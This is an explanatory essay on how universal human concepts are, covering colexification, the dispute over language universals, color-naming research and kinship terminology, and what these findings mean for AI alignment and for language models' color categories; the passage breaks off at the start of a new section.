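# How universal human concepts are: evidence from the world's languages and what it means for AI alignment

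## The question of shared concepts and its place in AI alignment

Languages differ in what their words cover. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether speakers of different languages also think differently, or whether people everywhere have the same concepts and label them differently. The answer matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because some alignment plans are based on the assumption that people share concepts an AI could learn.

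The Swahili word *tumbo* means both "belly" and "womb", and the Yoruba word *irun* means both "hair" and "wool". Liu, Ye and colleagues (2023) write in *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* that Swahili has "a single concept" where English has two. But a shared word does not show that speakers have a single concept. A Swahili-speaking midwife presumably knows the difference between the womb and the part of the body that contains it, even if she uses one word for both. Having one word might still lead speakers to group the two more readily, or to notice the difference less often, but testing that takes an experiment with speakers rather than a dictionary.

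A concept is a mental representation that a person uses to sort things, reason about them and generalize, and it may or may not have its own word. A semantic category is the set of things or situations that one word of a language covers. *Tumbo* and "belly" are different semantic categories, but the concepts may or may not differ. Malt and Majid (2013), in *How thought is mapped into words*, point out a problem for psychologists, who have often studied concepts by picking English words such as "triangle" or "robin". If English words reveal concepts, speakers of languages that divide things up differently must have many different concepts, but if everyone has the same concepts, English words are a poor guide to them.

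Linguists call the *tumbo* pattern colexification: the use of one word for two meanings that other languages keep apart. François (2008) proposed the term in *Semantic maps and the typology of colexification* because it doesn't imply a reason why the meanings share a word. *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples with different reasons, including Vietnamese *xanh*, which has one broad meaning that covers blue and green, German *böse*, which has the related meanings "angry" and "evil", and English "ear", which names a part of the body and a part of a cereal plant because two words happen to sound the same. François compares English "straight" with French *droit*. Both can mean rectilinear, honest and directly, but *droit* also means right-hand, and "straight" also describes undiluted whisky.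 French speakers can conceive of undiluted whisky even though *droit* doesn't describe it.

### What "universal" can mean

Someone who calls a concept universal may mean that every language has a word for it, that every person can form it, or that the ways languages group things under words all fall within the same limits. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Most languages have different words for older and younger siblings, as Malt and Majid note. English does not, but its speakers easily understand the idea of an elder sister, so the ability to form this concept may well be universal even though the word is not. People can also share a word without sharing the concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) retells a well-known finding about young children who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and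 a tall, thin one. The children believe that the tall glass contains more. Parent and child both have the word "more", but on this reading the child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume.

Languages can share limits on how they group events even when their words do not match. In a study that Malt and Majid describe, Majid, Boster and Bowerman showed speakers of 28 languages the same video clips of a person opening, slicing, smashing or otherwise separating objects. The speakers described each clip, and the researchers analyzed statistically which clips were described with the same verb. In every language, the verbs separated reversible actions, such as opening, from permanent ones. Among the permanent ones, they separated actions where the place of the break is predictable (cutting a carrot with a knife) from those where it is not (smashing a plate). Yet speakers of Yélî Dnye, on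 an island of Papua New Guinea, used three verbs for the whole set, while speakers of Tzeltal, in Mexico, used more than fifty, so the two sets of verbs cannot be translated one for one. Malt and Majid infer that people everywhere are sensitive to certain properties of events. They are still drawing conclusions about minds from words, but the inference is safer than usual because it does not depend on the vocabulary of any single language.

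### The dispute over universals

Universalism, at one end of the debate, is the view that human minds have the same basic concepts and that words attach to them. In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a strong version, in which people think in an innate language of thought. The psychologist Steven Pinker later called this language "mentalese" and described knowing a language as knowing how to translate mentalese into strings of words and back. On this view, a child learning Swahili and a child learning English would differ only in the labels they learn for the same concepts.

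The contrasting view is linguistic relativity, the thesis that the language people speak affects how they perceive, remember or reason. In a strong version, a language fixes which thoughts its speakers can have. In weaker versions, it makes some distinctions quicker to draw or easier to remember, which is compatible with the view that everyone can learn nearly all concepts.

Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson, two linguists with long experience of fieldwork, made the best-known recent attack on universalism in *The myth of language universals* (2009). They objected to cognitive scientists' habit of treating all languages as variants of one pattern. They took lists of features that every language supposedly has and gave a counterexample to each. On meaning, they reported that Guugu Yimithirr, in Australia, has no word or construction for "if", that Tzeltal has none for "or", and that Yélî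 Dnye has no words for "hand" or "leg". They allowed that such gaps often only make a thought more cumbersome to express, but held that the lack of numerals in some languages limits what speakers can express at all.

Evans and Levinson took their classification of universals from the linguist Joseph Greenberg. A universal can be exceptionless or a tendency, and it can apply to all languages or only to those that have some other feature. They argued that almost nothing interesting is true of every language. Conditional rules do better but also have exceptions. One rule is that a language with a special form for exactly two things also has a plural. Nen, a language of New Guinea, is an exception, because its basic verb stem means "two" and a suffix changes this to "either one, or three and more". Evans and Levinson rejected the idea of a common blueprint for languages and thought that most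 shared patterns were tendencies, which they attributed to shared perception, shared communication needs and shared history. They expected most if not all languages to have words for kin, body parts and celestial bodies.

Guugu Yimithirr has no word for "if", but that does not show that its speakers cannot reason conditionally. Paul Smolensky and Emmanuel Dupoux made a version of this point in a commentary published with Evans and Levinson (2009). They argued that a counterexample to a universal about the surface form of languages does not refute a universal about human minds. Evans and Levinson replied that the evidence about minds is itself behavior and perception, and that any hidden structure a theory posits must be justified by the predictions it yields. Biologists, they remarked, do not credit a snail with an internal copy of the equations that describe its shell. Both points seem right,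 so a relativist about concepts needs evidence beyond differences in wording, and a universalist cannot dismiss those differences as superficial without further evidence.

Other critics disputed the examples. Evans and Levinson had described a number marker in Kiowa that means roughly "of unexpected number". On "leg" it means one or more than two, and on "stone" it means exactly two. David Pesetsky checked their source and found that the language was Jemez, and that the marker's meaning depends on the class a noun belongs to, much as grammatical gender does in French. "Nose" is in the same class as "leg", and "arm" is in the same class as "stone". If the marker revealed what Jemez speakers expect, they would find it odd for a person to have one nose or two arms. The example shows the risk of inferring how people see the world from one feature of their grammar.

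Pinker and Ray Jackendoff complained instead that Evans and Levinson had never asked which conceivable languages do not exist. For example, no known language organizes its sentences around predator and prey rather than doer and undergoer. But Pinker and Jackendoff agreed that generalizations across languages are likely to have exceptions, and they recast universal grammar, the inborn equipment for language that Noam Chomsky proposed, as a set of learning mechanisms that may work as strong biases. The two camps are therefore closer on whether constraints exist than the article's title suggests, but they remain far apart on whether any of those constraints are specific to language.

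### Two difficulties of method

Counting languages can overstate the evidence for a shared concept, because languages inherit patterns from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbors. Suppose forty languages use one word for both belly and womb. If all forty inherited this pattern from a single ancestor, it arose once, and the other thirty-nine cases add almost no evidence. Evans and Levinson estimated that the world's roughly 7,000 languages fall into 300 to 400 groups with no demonstrated relation between them, and that fewer than a tenth of the languages have a decent grammar and dictionary.

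Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed universals of grammar against a database of 2,430 languages. Each was an if-then claim, such as that if a language's normal order is subject, object, verb, it will put words like "in" and "for" after the noun. When the researchers treated every language as an independent case, 174 of the 191 (91 percent) had support. When they allowed for common descent and geography, 89 did (47 percent). They then tested whether the paired features in those 89 had tended to change together along the branches of the language family tree. Sixty passed, or 31 percent of the original list.

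The result partly supports each side of the 2009 dispute. Most of the proposed universals fail, but the surviving combinations have evolved repeatedly in different families and regions, which is hard to explain without some shared pressure on speakers. Verkerk and colleagues could not identify that pressure. They also excluded universals about meaning, so the percentages don't apply directly to vocabulary. Still, a raw count of languages that share a colexification needs the same kind of correction.

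The other difficulty is that word lists tend to reflect the distinctions made in the languages their makers had in mind. To compare vocabularies, a linguist usually starts from a list of meanings and collects each language's word for each one. Lists for Southeast Asia may have a single entry, ARM OR HAND, because linguists already know that the local languages use one word for both. Tjuka and colleagues found that an earlier version of their database had treated such entries as single meanings, and so had missed the colexifications it was meant to record. They split 85 of these broad entries into narrower ones, and this change accounts for 107,921 of the 1,443,325 word forms in the new version.

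Liu and colleagues used Bible translations, always starting from English. Their program takes an English word such as "hair", finds the strings of letters that turn up in the same verses in the other language, and then checks which English words match those strings. From Yoruba *irun* it returns "hair" and "wool", so it records a difference from English. If a language had separate words for two kinds of hair, both would lead back to "hair" alone, and the program would find no difference. François acknowledged the same bias in his own method and recommended adding languages, because each may have distinctions that the starting language lacks. Adding languages reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because a distinction is listed only after someone has looked at a language that has it.

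Language models offer a way to compare meanings without a list, using embeddings, which are series of numbers that represent words so that words with similar uses lie close together. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, identify a concept with the cloud of embeddings that an expression produces across many sentences. They argue that evaluations of multilingual models assume every concept has an equivalent in every other language, so that one could translate there and back without loss. Their counterexample is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*. "Worked hard" falls near the middle of its cloud, but uses of the Mandarin phrase also vary with social rank and with who owes what to whom, unlike uses of the English phrase. A benchmark with one reference translation cannot detect this mismatch. Hsieh and Lian grant that their evidence does not settle whether more training data would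 fix the failures they report. Such a cloud also reflects how people use an expression, so it represents a semantic category better than it represents a concept in anyone's head.

### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue or respect what people want it to, such as honesty or the avoidance of harm. Definitions vary, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the literature, calls many of them shallow. Under any of these definitions, an AI told to avoid harm needs a concept of harm that matches what people mean by the word. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyzes systems that infer what a person wants by watching what the person does. A system that ignores which concepts the person is using will systematically misjudge what the person wants, however good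 its inference is otherwise. A system can also use the right word without having the right concept. A 2024 paper by Rane and colleagues cites an image classifier that applied the label "wolf" based on snow in the background. Some researchers hope that a capable AI will arrive at human concepts just by learning about the world, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis.

All of this assumes that people share concepts for an AI to match. Rane and colleagues expect agreement to be easier among people than between people and machines because people already conceive of the world in much the same way. Others doubt that the overlap goes far enough. *Alignment Games* (2026) lists cultural variation among the sources of systematic difference in conceptual systems, and *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones. Such differences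 would cause problems beyond ordinary moral disagreement. Two people who share a concept of harm can argue about whether a particular harm is justified. But if one counts an insult to a dead ancestor as a harm and the other counts only injury to the living, an AI told to avoid harm will misread the instruction for one of them, even if it has learned the other's concept perfectly.

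## Color words

Color is easier to study than harm, because a researcher can show people anywhere the same colored chip and write down what they call it. The spectrum is continuous, so nothing in the light marks where green stops and blue begins. If languages still put their boundaries in similar places, the reason must be how people see, what they talk about or how they learn words. Color has become the standard test case for shared concepts, first in human languages and more recently in AI models.

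### Eleven categories and the World Color Survey

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay published *Basic Color Terms*, a comparison of 20 languages. They argued that every language draws its basic color terms from one inventory of eleven categories, whose English names are black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* summarizes the criteria for a basic term, which must be a single word, not name a shade of another color, come readily to speakers' minds and apply to more than a few kinds of object ("blonde" fails because it describes little besides hair and wood).

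Berlin and Kay also proposed that languages gain these terms in a partly fixed order. A language with two terms has one for dark and one for light colors. Red comes third, then yellow and green in either order, then blue, then brown. Purple, pink, orange and gray come last. If this is right, a language with a word for blue will also have words for red, yellow and green.

Berlin and Kay's evidence was thin. *Resolving the question of color naming universals* (Kay and Regier, 2003) lists the problems. Seventeen of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies. For most languages, Berlin and Kay tested one speaker, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and all the speakers also knew English. Berlin and Kay judged by eye whether the categories clustered, although people often see clusters in random points.

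In response, researchers launched the World Color Survey to check both the shared constraints and the order of development, according to Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey*. Fieldworkers interviewed speakers of 110 unwritten languages in small-scale societies, about 24 people per language and monolinguals where possible. Each person named the colors of 330 chips and picked out the best examples of each basic color term. The chips included 320 that covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness and ten that ran from black through gray to white.

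Kay and Terry Regier then replaced the judgment by eye with a statistical test. For every color term, they found the average position of the chips that speakers called by that name. They measured positions in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colors approximates how different they look. They then added up the distances from each term to the nearest term in every other language. A low total means that terms from different languages cluster. To see what chance would produce, they rotated each language's terms around the hue circle by a random amount and recalculated the total 1,000 times, with new rotations each time. Rotation keeps the spacing within each language and removes only the agreement between languages. The real total was lower than all 1,000 random ones.

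The survey languages were also closer to Berlin and Kay's 20 languages than in any of 1,000 random versions, and this result held after Kay and Regier removed the three unwritten languages from the older sample. On average, each chip at the center of one of the eleven English color categories was also the center of 153 individual speakers' terms, compared with 61 for each of the other chips.

These tests treat languages as independent, so the problem of common descent applies here too. The survey counts two dialects of Tarahumara separately, for example. But it covers the Americas, Africa, Asia, New Guinea and Australia, and inheritance probably can't explain why unrelated languages on different continents agree. Correcting for common descent would probably weaken the result but not eliminate it.

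The result does not support the original claim about words, because no list of eleven color words appears in every language. Most languages in the survey have one term for both green and blue, and almost none has separate terms for pink and orange. The color data fit better with what *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) calls a lexical property universal, a property that all words of some kind share. Color terms tend to center on certain points in color space and to cover unbroken regions of it.

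### Languages that fit poorly

Asking someone to name 330 color chips assumes that color is a subject they have words for. *Why there are no 'colour universals' in language and thought* (Wierzbicka, 2008) objects that many languages have no word for "color" and no way to ask what color something is. *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms* (Levinson, 2000) uses Yélî Dnye to argue that some languages have only the beginnings of a color vocabulary and leave much of the color space unnamed.

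The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, are a similar case. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hadza speakers often gave no name for a color chip and agreed little on the names they did give. Yet the usage of many individuals, taken together, contained the familiar color categories in an early form. This suggests that people share a tendency to group colors in similar ways, even without a settled vocabulary for them.

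Other languages have color words but divide colors differently from English. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* gives the example of Zuni, whose word for yellow also covers orange. In Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, one category covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another covers parts of green, yellow and orange.

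Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff asked whether such differences extend beyond naming. According to Kay and Regier, they found that Berinmo speakers were better at telling colors apart from memory when the colors lay on opposite sides of a Berinmo boundary, but not when they lay on opposite sides of an English one. English speakers showed the reverse pattern. Some researchers concluded that color categories are largely arbitrary, apart from very general rules, such as the rule that one category cannot cover two unconnected regions.

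That conclusion is too strong if applied to all 110 survey languages, whose color terms cluster more than arbitrary ones would. But the clustering is in the centers of categories, while the Berinmo findings are about their boundaries. Speakers of different languages can agree fairly well on the best example of red and still disagree about where red ends.

Steven Pinker had already raised a different objection to experiments of this kind. People who have to remember a color can store its name as well as its appearance, and having both improves their recall. If so, a memory advantage at a Berinmo color boundary shows that Berinmo speakers use their color words as reminders, which hardly anyone would deny.

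### The Russian blues

*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment designed to meet that objection. Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. The researchers showed Russian and English speakers three blue squares at once, one above and two below, and asked which lower square was identical to the upper one. All the squares stayed in view, so there was little to remember, and each question had one correct answer. The researchers measured how quickly people responded.

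The colors came from a series of 20 blues. In some trials the two lower squares fell on the same side of a participant's own boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy*, and in others on opposite sides. English speakers also had a boundary, between "light blue" and "dark blue", in almost the same place as the Russian one.

After exclusions, each group had 21 speakers. When the two lower squares were close in color, Russian speakers took 1,288 milliseconds if both had the same name and 1,164 if the names differed, an advantage of 124 milliseconds. English speakers took 914 and 900 milliseconds, not a reliable difference. When the colors were further apart, neither group showed an advantage.

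Participants also did the task while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, which occupies the language system, or while remembering a pattern of shaded squares in a grid, which doesn't. The Russian advantage was almost unchanged when participants remembered the pattern, but it disappeared when they rehearsed the digits. Responses across the boundary were then about 65 milliseconds slower than responses within one side of it, though this reversal was not statistically significant.

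If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened vision around the boundary, rehearsing digits should not have mattered. Jonathan Winawer and colleagues concluded that words influence the decision as people make it. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* adds that this need not be deliberate, because people may use color names silently and spontaneously. The digit result also counts against vision scientist Angela Brown's suggestion to BioEd Online at the time that Russians may have a word for light blue because they already see it as distinct. A difference in the eyes would presumably persist during a memory task.

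The accuracy results fit less well. Without interference, Russian speakers were more accurate on close colors with the same name (93 percent) than on those with different names (87 percent). They may have traded some accuracy for speed, although Winawer and colleagues ran two further analyses and thought this could not explain their findings.

Greek also has separate words for light and dark blue. *Language and Color Perception* cites a study in which Greek speakers had a stronger brain response than English speakers to a change between those two blues. In the simulations in *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, a network that learned Russian-style color words separated shades of blue more than one that learned English-style words (11.93 against 7.92 on a measure of dissimilarity), while the two barely differed on greens. The difference is built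 into the network's learned connections, whereas the digit task suggests that in people it is more temporary.

English speakers can tell light from dark blue and place the border where Russian speakers do, but only Russian speakers use the distinction by habit. This is a weak form of linguistic relativity. It makes a difference of about a tenth of a second on difficult comparisons, and it gives no reason to think that either group lacks a concept the other has.

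In a 2017 study, Alice Skelton, Anna Franklin and colleagues familiarized infants of four to six months with one hue and then showed them a new one. Longer looking at the new hue suggests that an infant treats it as a different color. The infants' responses divided the hues into five groups, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and these divisions matched common ones in the World Color Survey. The infants were too young to have learned the divisions from language. But most languages in the survey have one name for green and blue, which infants separate, so languages don't necessarily name every division that infants make. Winawer and colleagues cite a study which found that children's memory for colors comes to reflect their language as they learn color words.

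### Color vocabularies as compression

The clustering and the variation may have a common explanation. A vocabulary with one color word is simple but gives a listener no information about color, while one with a separate word for each of 330 chips is precise but complicated. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* that languages strike nearly the best possible balance between simplicity and precision.

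In their model, a speaker sees a color and has a meaning in mind. Because perception is imprecise, the meaning M is a set of probabilities spread over several similar colors. The speaker chooses a word W, and the listener uses it to estimate the color U. Complexity, written I(M;W), is the information in bits that the word carries about the speaker's meaning. Accuracy, I(W;U), is the information it gives the listener about the color. The best vocabulary is the one that minimizes

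I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

where β sets how much accuracy counts relative to simplicity.

Suppose there are only four colors, all equally likely to come up, with the meanings (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), (0.3, 0.7, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3) and (0, 0, 0.3, 0.7). The first two colors are easy to confuse, and so are the last two. A language with two words could group the first color with the second and the third with the fourth, or the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Both vocabularies have a complexity of 1 bit, because the speaker chooses between two equally likely words.

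The two naming systems differ greatly in accuracy. Before hearing a word, the listener considers four colors equally likely, an uncertainty of 2 bits. If the words group neighboring colors, the first word changes the probabilities to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The uncertainty falls to 1 bit, so the word supplies 1 bit of information. If the words group alternate colors, the first word changes the probabilities to (0.35, 0.15, 0.35, 0.15). The uncertainty falls only to about 1.88 bits, so the word supplies about 0.12 bits.

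| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Quantity to minimize, β = 2 | Quantity to minimize, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, neighbors grouped | 1 | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| Two words, alternate colors grouped | 1 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.19 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.12 | −0.24 | −9.19 |

When β is 2, grouping neighboring colors gives the lowest value in the table. When β is 10, accuracy is weighted so heavily that gaining another 0.12 bits of it outweighs adding a second bit of complexity, so using four words gives a slightly lower value than grouping neighbors. Grouping alternate colors never gives the lowest value.

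Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues did this calculation for the survey's 330 chips, using CIELAB distances to determine which colors are easily confused. All 110 survey languages and American English came close to the theoretical optimum. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting color terms. The ideal vocabularies also resembled the real ones more closely than the earlier theory's did. As β rises, the ideal vocabulary gains new categories in sudden steps that resemble the stages Berlin and Kay proposed. Similar analyses exist for other parts of language, including kinship terms and evidentials (grammatical markers of how a speaker knows something).

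### Why efficiency leaves room for variation

Many different vocabularies can be close to optimal, partly because β can vary. In the table, one word is best when β is below 1, and larger vocabularies become best as β increases. A language with few color terms can be as efficient as one with many if its speakers rarely need to be exact about color.

Different vocabularies can also be equally good at the same β. Suppose the four colors form a ring and each is equally likely to be confused with either neighbor, so that the first has the meaning (0.6, 0.2, 0, 0.2), the second (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0), and so on. A language could have one word for the first and second colors and another for the third and fourth, or it could pair the second with the third and the fourth with the first. Both vocabularies have a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of 0.28 bits.

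Real color space also allows many efficient ways to divide it into categories, though it isn't a perfect ring. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024) generated artificial vocabularies of three to ten terms by placing category centers at random on the color chart and assigning each color chip mostly to nearby centers. All were highly efficient, and on average more efficient than the real languages. Yet 38 percent were unlike any language in the World Color Survey. So a learner that shares people's color vision and divides colors efficiently could still end up with categories that no known human language has.

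How often people need to talk about each color can break such ties. Suppose the first and second colors in the ring each come up four times as often as each of the others. If those two share a word, the vocabulary has 0.18 bits of accuracy and 0.72 bits of complexity. If they have different words, it has 0.29 bits of accuracy and 1 bit of complexity, which is more accuracy per bit of complexity. The best boundary now runs between the two common colors, although their appearance has not changed.

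Edward Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that needs of this kind shape real vocabularies. They found that, across languages, people communicate warm colors more precisely than cool ones, and that the objects people talk about tend to be warm-colored. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues replied in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) that the structure of color vision could by itself produce the advantage for warm colors, but they found other signs that need matters. Their main model estimates needs from naming data and averages them over all languages, so it cannot show how much of the difference between two languages comes from what their speakers talk about.

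### How a vocabulary becomes efficient

Iterated learning is one process that might make color vocabularies efficient without speakers calculating bits when they choose words. One person learns a vocabulary from examples, then produces the examples from which the next person learns. Each learner sees only a sample and fills the gaps according to their own biases, and the effects of these biases accumulate from one learner to the next.

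Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths tried this with people in 2013. They started 20 chains, each with two to six invented words randomly assigned to colors. Each participant studied some examples and then labeled all 330 color chips, and some of those labels became the examples for the next participant. Over 13 generations, the random vocabularies became orderly and similar to those in the World Color Survey.

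Communication is another possible explanation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to identify colors by exchanging signals. The networks' vocabularies matched human ones in their balance of complexity and accuracy. They attributed this match to discrete signals rather than human biology. But the networks' categories sometimes differed from human ones, as expected from the results with random vocabularies.

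Carlsson and colleagues combined learning and communication in one simulation. Each generation had a speaker and a listener, both small neural networks, which learned from the previous generation, practiced communicating with each other, and then supplied examples to the next. This produced vocabularies that were both efficient and similar to human ones. Learning alone and communication alone did so less clearly.

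The number of partners may also matter. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, trained networks on English color names and then had them play a game of picking out colors. The networks communicated well, but their categories became scattered, and the region for "green" no longer resembled the one people use. A speaker network that talked with many listeners kept more compact categories, probably because private conventions with a single partner were no longer useful. An AI system's success at communicating with one partner is therefore weak evidence of shared categories.

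### Color naming in language models

Language models are a harder case than these small networks, because they learn from human text and might simply repeat human categories. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) tested whether models name colors as English speakers do and whether they have their own bias toward efficient vocabularies.

In the naming test, 39 models from six families labeled the 330 survey chips, one at a time, with one of 14 English color words. The models received each chip's sRGB coordinates, the amounts of red, green and blue that a screen uses to display it, and those that accept images also saw colored squares. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English usage, but many others did not, despite training on vast amounts of English. Larger models generally did better, as did models with extra training to follow instructions,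 though Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, still did poorly. Two models produced categories closer to those of Mayoruna, a language of Peru, than to those of English. The larger models did no better with images than with coordinates.

The researchers also gave the four best models the same colors in CIELAB coordinates. All four did much worse, and their categories became noisy. CIELAB follows human judgments of similarity more closely than sRGB does, so one might expect a model that organized colors as people see them to handle these coordinates. Nathaniel Imel and Zaslavsky consider this a key difference between how models and people represent color.

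The failure implies that the models' grasp of color words depends on familiar notation. Red, green and blue values are common in web pages and software, often next to color names, while CIELAB values are presumably much rarer. The failure is weaker evidence about how models organize colors internally, since a person could not name a color from three CIELAB numbers either. But a model that uses "green" as English speakers do with one kind of input may not do so with another.

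In the second test, four large models replaced the people in Xu's experiment. The prompt gave a model six examples for each available word, each pairing color coordinates with an invented word such as "Tovo" or "Feglu". It called the coordinates "features" and never mentioned color. The model then labeled all 330 chips, and a random sample of its labels became the examples for the next generation. Each chain ran for up to 13 generations, starting from random pairings, with either two to six words or 14.

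In all four models, vocabularies moved toward the theoretical limit, mostly within about four generations, and came to resemble human ones more closely. But only Gemini 2.0 ended with vocabularies across the whole human range of complexity. Gemma, Qwen and Llama ended with simple vocabularies that had few categories. That makes their efficiency less impressive, because a vocabulary with one word is also perfectly efficient, as the first row of the table shows. Across four smaller models, 19 of the 20 chains ended with one word for all colors.

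Two checks suggest that Gemini's result is not trivial. When the researchers shifted its final vocabularies around the hue circle, much as Kay and Regier had done, the vocabularies became less efficient and less like human ones. This check was less conclusive for the other models. In the 14-word condition, Gemini also did better than a simple program that gave each chip the label of the nearest example in sRGB space. The best of the other models did worse than this program.

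Imel and Zaslavsky infer that Gemini has a human-like bias toward efficiency and is not just imitating its training data. The invented words rule out simple copying of English labels, but Gemini may still have recognized the numbers as colors and relied on what it had learned from human text about which colors belong together. Gemini also developed compact categories over the generations when shown images of circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke. This adds only a little support for the inference, because the researchers did not measure how efficient those categories were. They acknowledge that the source of the bias is unknown, which limits how far such convergence can support the natural abstraction hypothesis.

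Models that name colors from images also agree with people most often on typical colors. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) compared six small models with human data. On 111 highly typical color chips, the models matched human names between 83 and 100 percent of the time. On all 330 chips, they matched two computer models of human naming 64 to 83 percent of the time.

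The researchers then let the models name 957 colors freely, 100 times each. All the models shared 21 English terms, which made up about two thirds of the answers. Beyond these, the models differed. One called a wide range of shades simply "blue", while another also used "light blue" and "dark blue" but applied its terms less consistently.

Their vocabularies also shrank in most other languages. The models shared 22 terms in Chinese and 13 in Spanish, but only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. Italian speakers use more color words than that, including two basic terms for blue, *blu* and *azzurro*. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the gap to uneven training data. The count also depends on the weakest model, because it excludes any term that even one model fails to use. More capable models can do better. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*,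 Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could reproduce both the English and the Russian systems when asked in the right language. Such a model has learned at least two ways of dividing up blue, and the language of the question influences which one it uses.

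## Kinship terms

Parentage, sex and birth order exist in every society, so people everywhere have the same basic family tree to describe. Adoption, remarriage and custom add relatives who are not on that tree, but researchers can still use it to compare languages. Kinship is in one respect a sharper test than color, because relatives such as a father and his brother are separate people, whereas blue shades into green. If languages group relatives differently, blurred boundaries cannot be the reason.

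Levinson (2012) points out in *Kinship and Human Thought* that English "uncle" covers the brothers of both parents and the husbands of their sisters. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, list five Hindi words for the same men: *tau* (father's elder brother), *chacha* (father's younger brother), *mama* (mother's brother), *phupha* (father's sister's husband) and *mausa* (mother's sister's husband). Hindi also separates a father's mother (*dadi*) from a mother's mother (*nani*). English speakers can easily follow these distinctions, so the two languages have different semantic categories but not obviously different concepts. However, a Hindi speaker has to know which side of the family an uncle is on before choosing a word for him.

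Other systems group some cousins with siblings. In the type that anthropologists call Iroquois or Dravidian, people use one word for a father and his brothers, and another for a mother and her sisters. The children of these "fathers" and "mothers" are then "brothers" and "sisters". A mother's brother and a father's sister have words of their own, and so do their children, whom anthropologists call cross cousins. All first cousins are equally close by blood, so the division depends only on whether the two linking parents are of the same sex. Kayardild, an Australian language, divides aunts in the same way. *Kin Against Kin* (Passmore, Barth and colleagues, 2021) reports that *ngamathu* means both a mother and her sisters, while *marrkathu* means only a father's sisters. Kayardild speakers presumably still distinguish their mothers from their mothers' sisters.

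### Six types and ten billion possibilities

In 1860 the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan heard an Iowa man on a Nebraska reservation call a small boy "uncle". Levinson describes this as the start of Morgan's lifelong study of kinship. In some kinship systems the word for a mother's brother also covers that man's son, so an "uncle" can be younger than the speaker. Morgan's successors sorted the world's systems into a few types. George Murdock's six types, named after societies that use them, became the standard.

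| Type | Parents' generation | Speaker's own generation |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian | "Mother" covers all aunts, "father" all uncles | "Brother" and "sister" cover all cousins |
| Eskimo | Parents have their own words; aunts and uncles on both sides share theirs | Siblings have their own words; all cousins go together |
| Iroquois (or Dravidian) | "Father" covers his brothers, "mother" her sisters; other aunts and uncles are separate | "Brother" and "sister" cover all cousins except cross cousins |
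| Sudanese | Each kind of aunt and uncle has its own word | Each kind of cousin has its own word |
| Crow | As in Iroquois | A father's sister's children share words with the father and his sister |
| Omaha | As in Iroquois | A mother's brother's children share words with the mother and her brother |

English has the type of kinship system that researchers still call Eskimo, a name that some Inuit find offensive. Latin had a Sudanese system, with separate words for a father's brother (*patruus*) and a mother's brother (*avunculus*). Italian, which descends from Latin, has one word, *zio*, for both and also merged the different words for cousins.

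Six is tiny compared with the number of possible systems. A language can name three relatives in five ways: with one word for all three, a separate word for each, or one word for any two of them and another for the third. There are 15 ways to name four relatives and 4,140 ways to name eight. *No universals in the cultural evolution of kinship terminology* (Passmore and Jordan, 2020) gives the total for siblings, cousins, parents and parents' siblings together as 10,480,142,147.

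Kinship systems are more varied than the six types suggest. Using data on 1,107 languages, Passmore and colleagues found that the pattern of terms in the parents' generation does not reliably predict the pattern among siblings and cousins, although the types assume that it does. *The global recurrence and variability of kinship terminology structure*, an analysis of 1,156 terminologies, also concludes that six types are too few. Still, most possible systems do not seem to occur. In a 1967 study of sibling terms, Sara Nerlove and Kimball Romney counted 4,140 possible systems, allowing for the sibling's sex, the speaker's sex and which of the two is older, and found 23 of them in 245 languages.

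### Short rules and useful words

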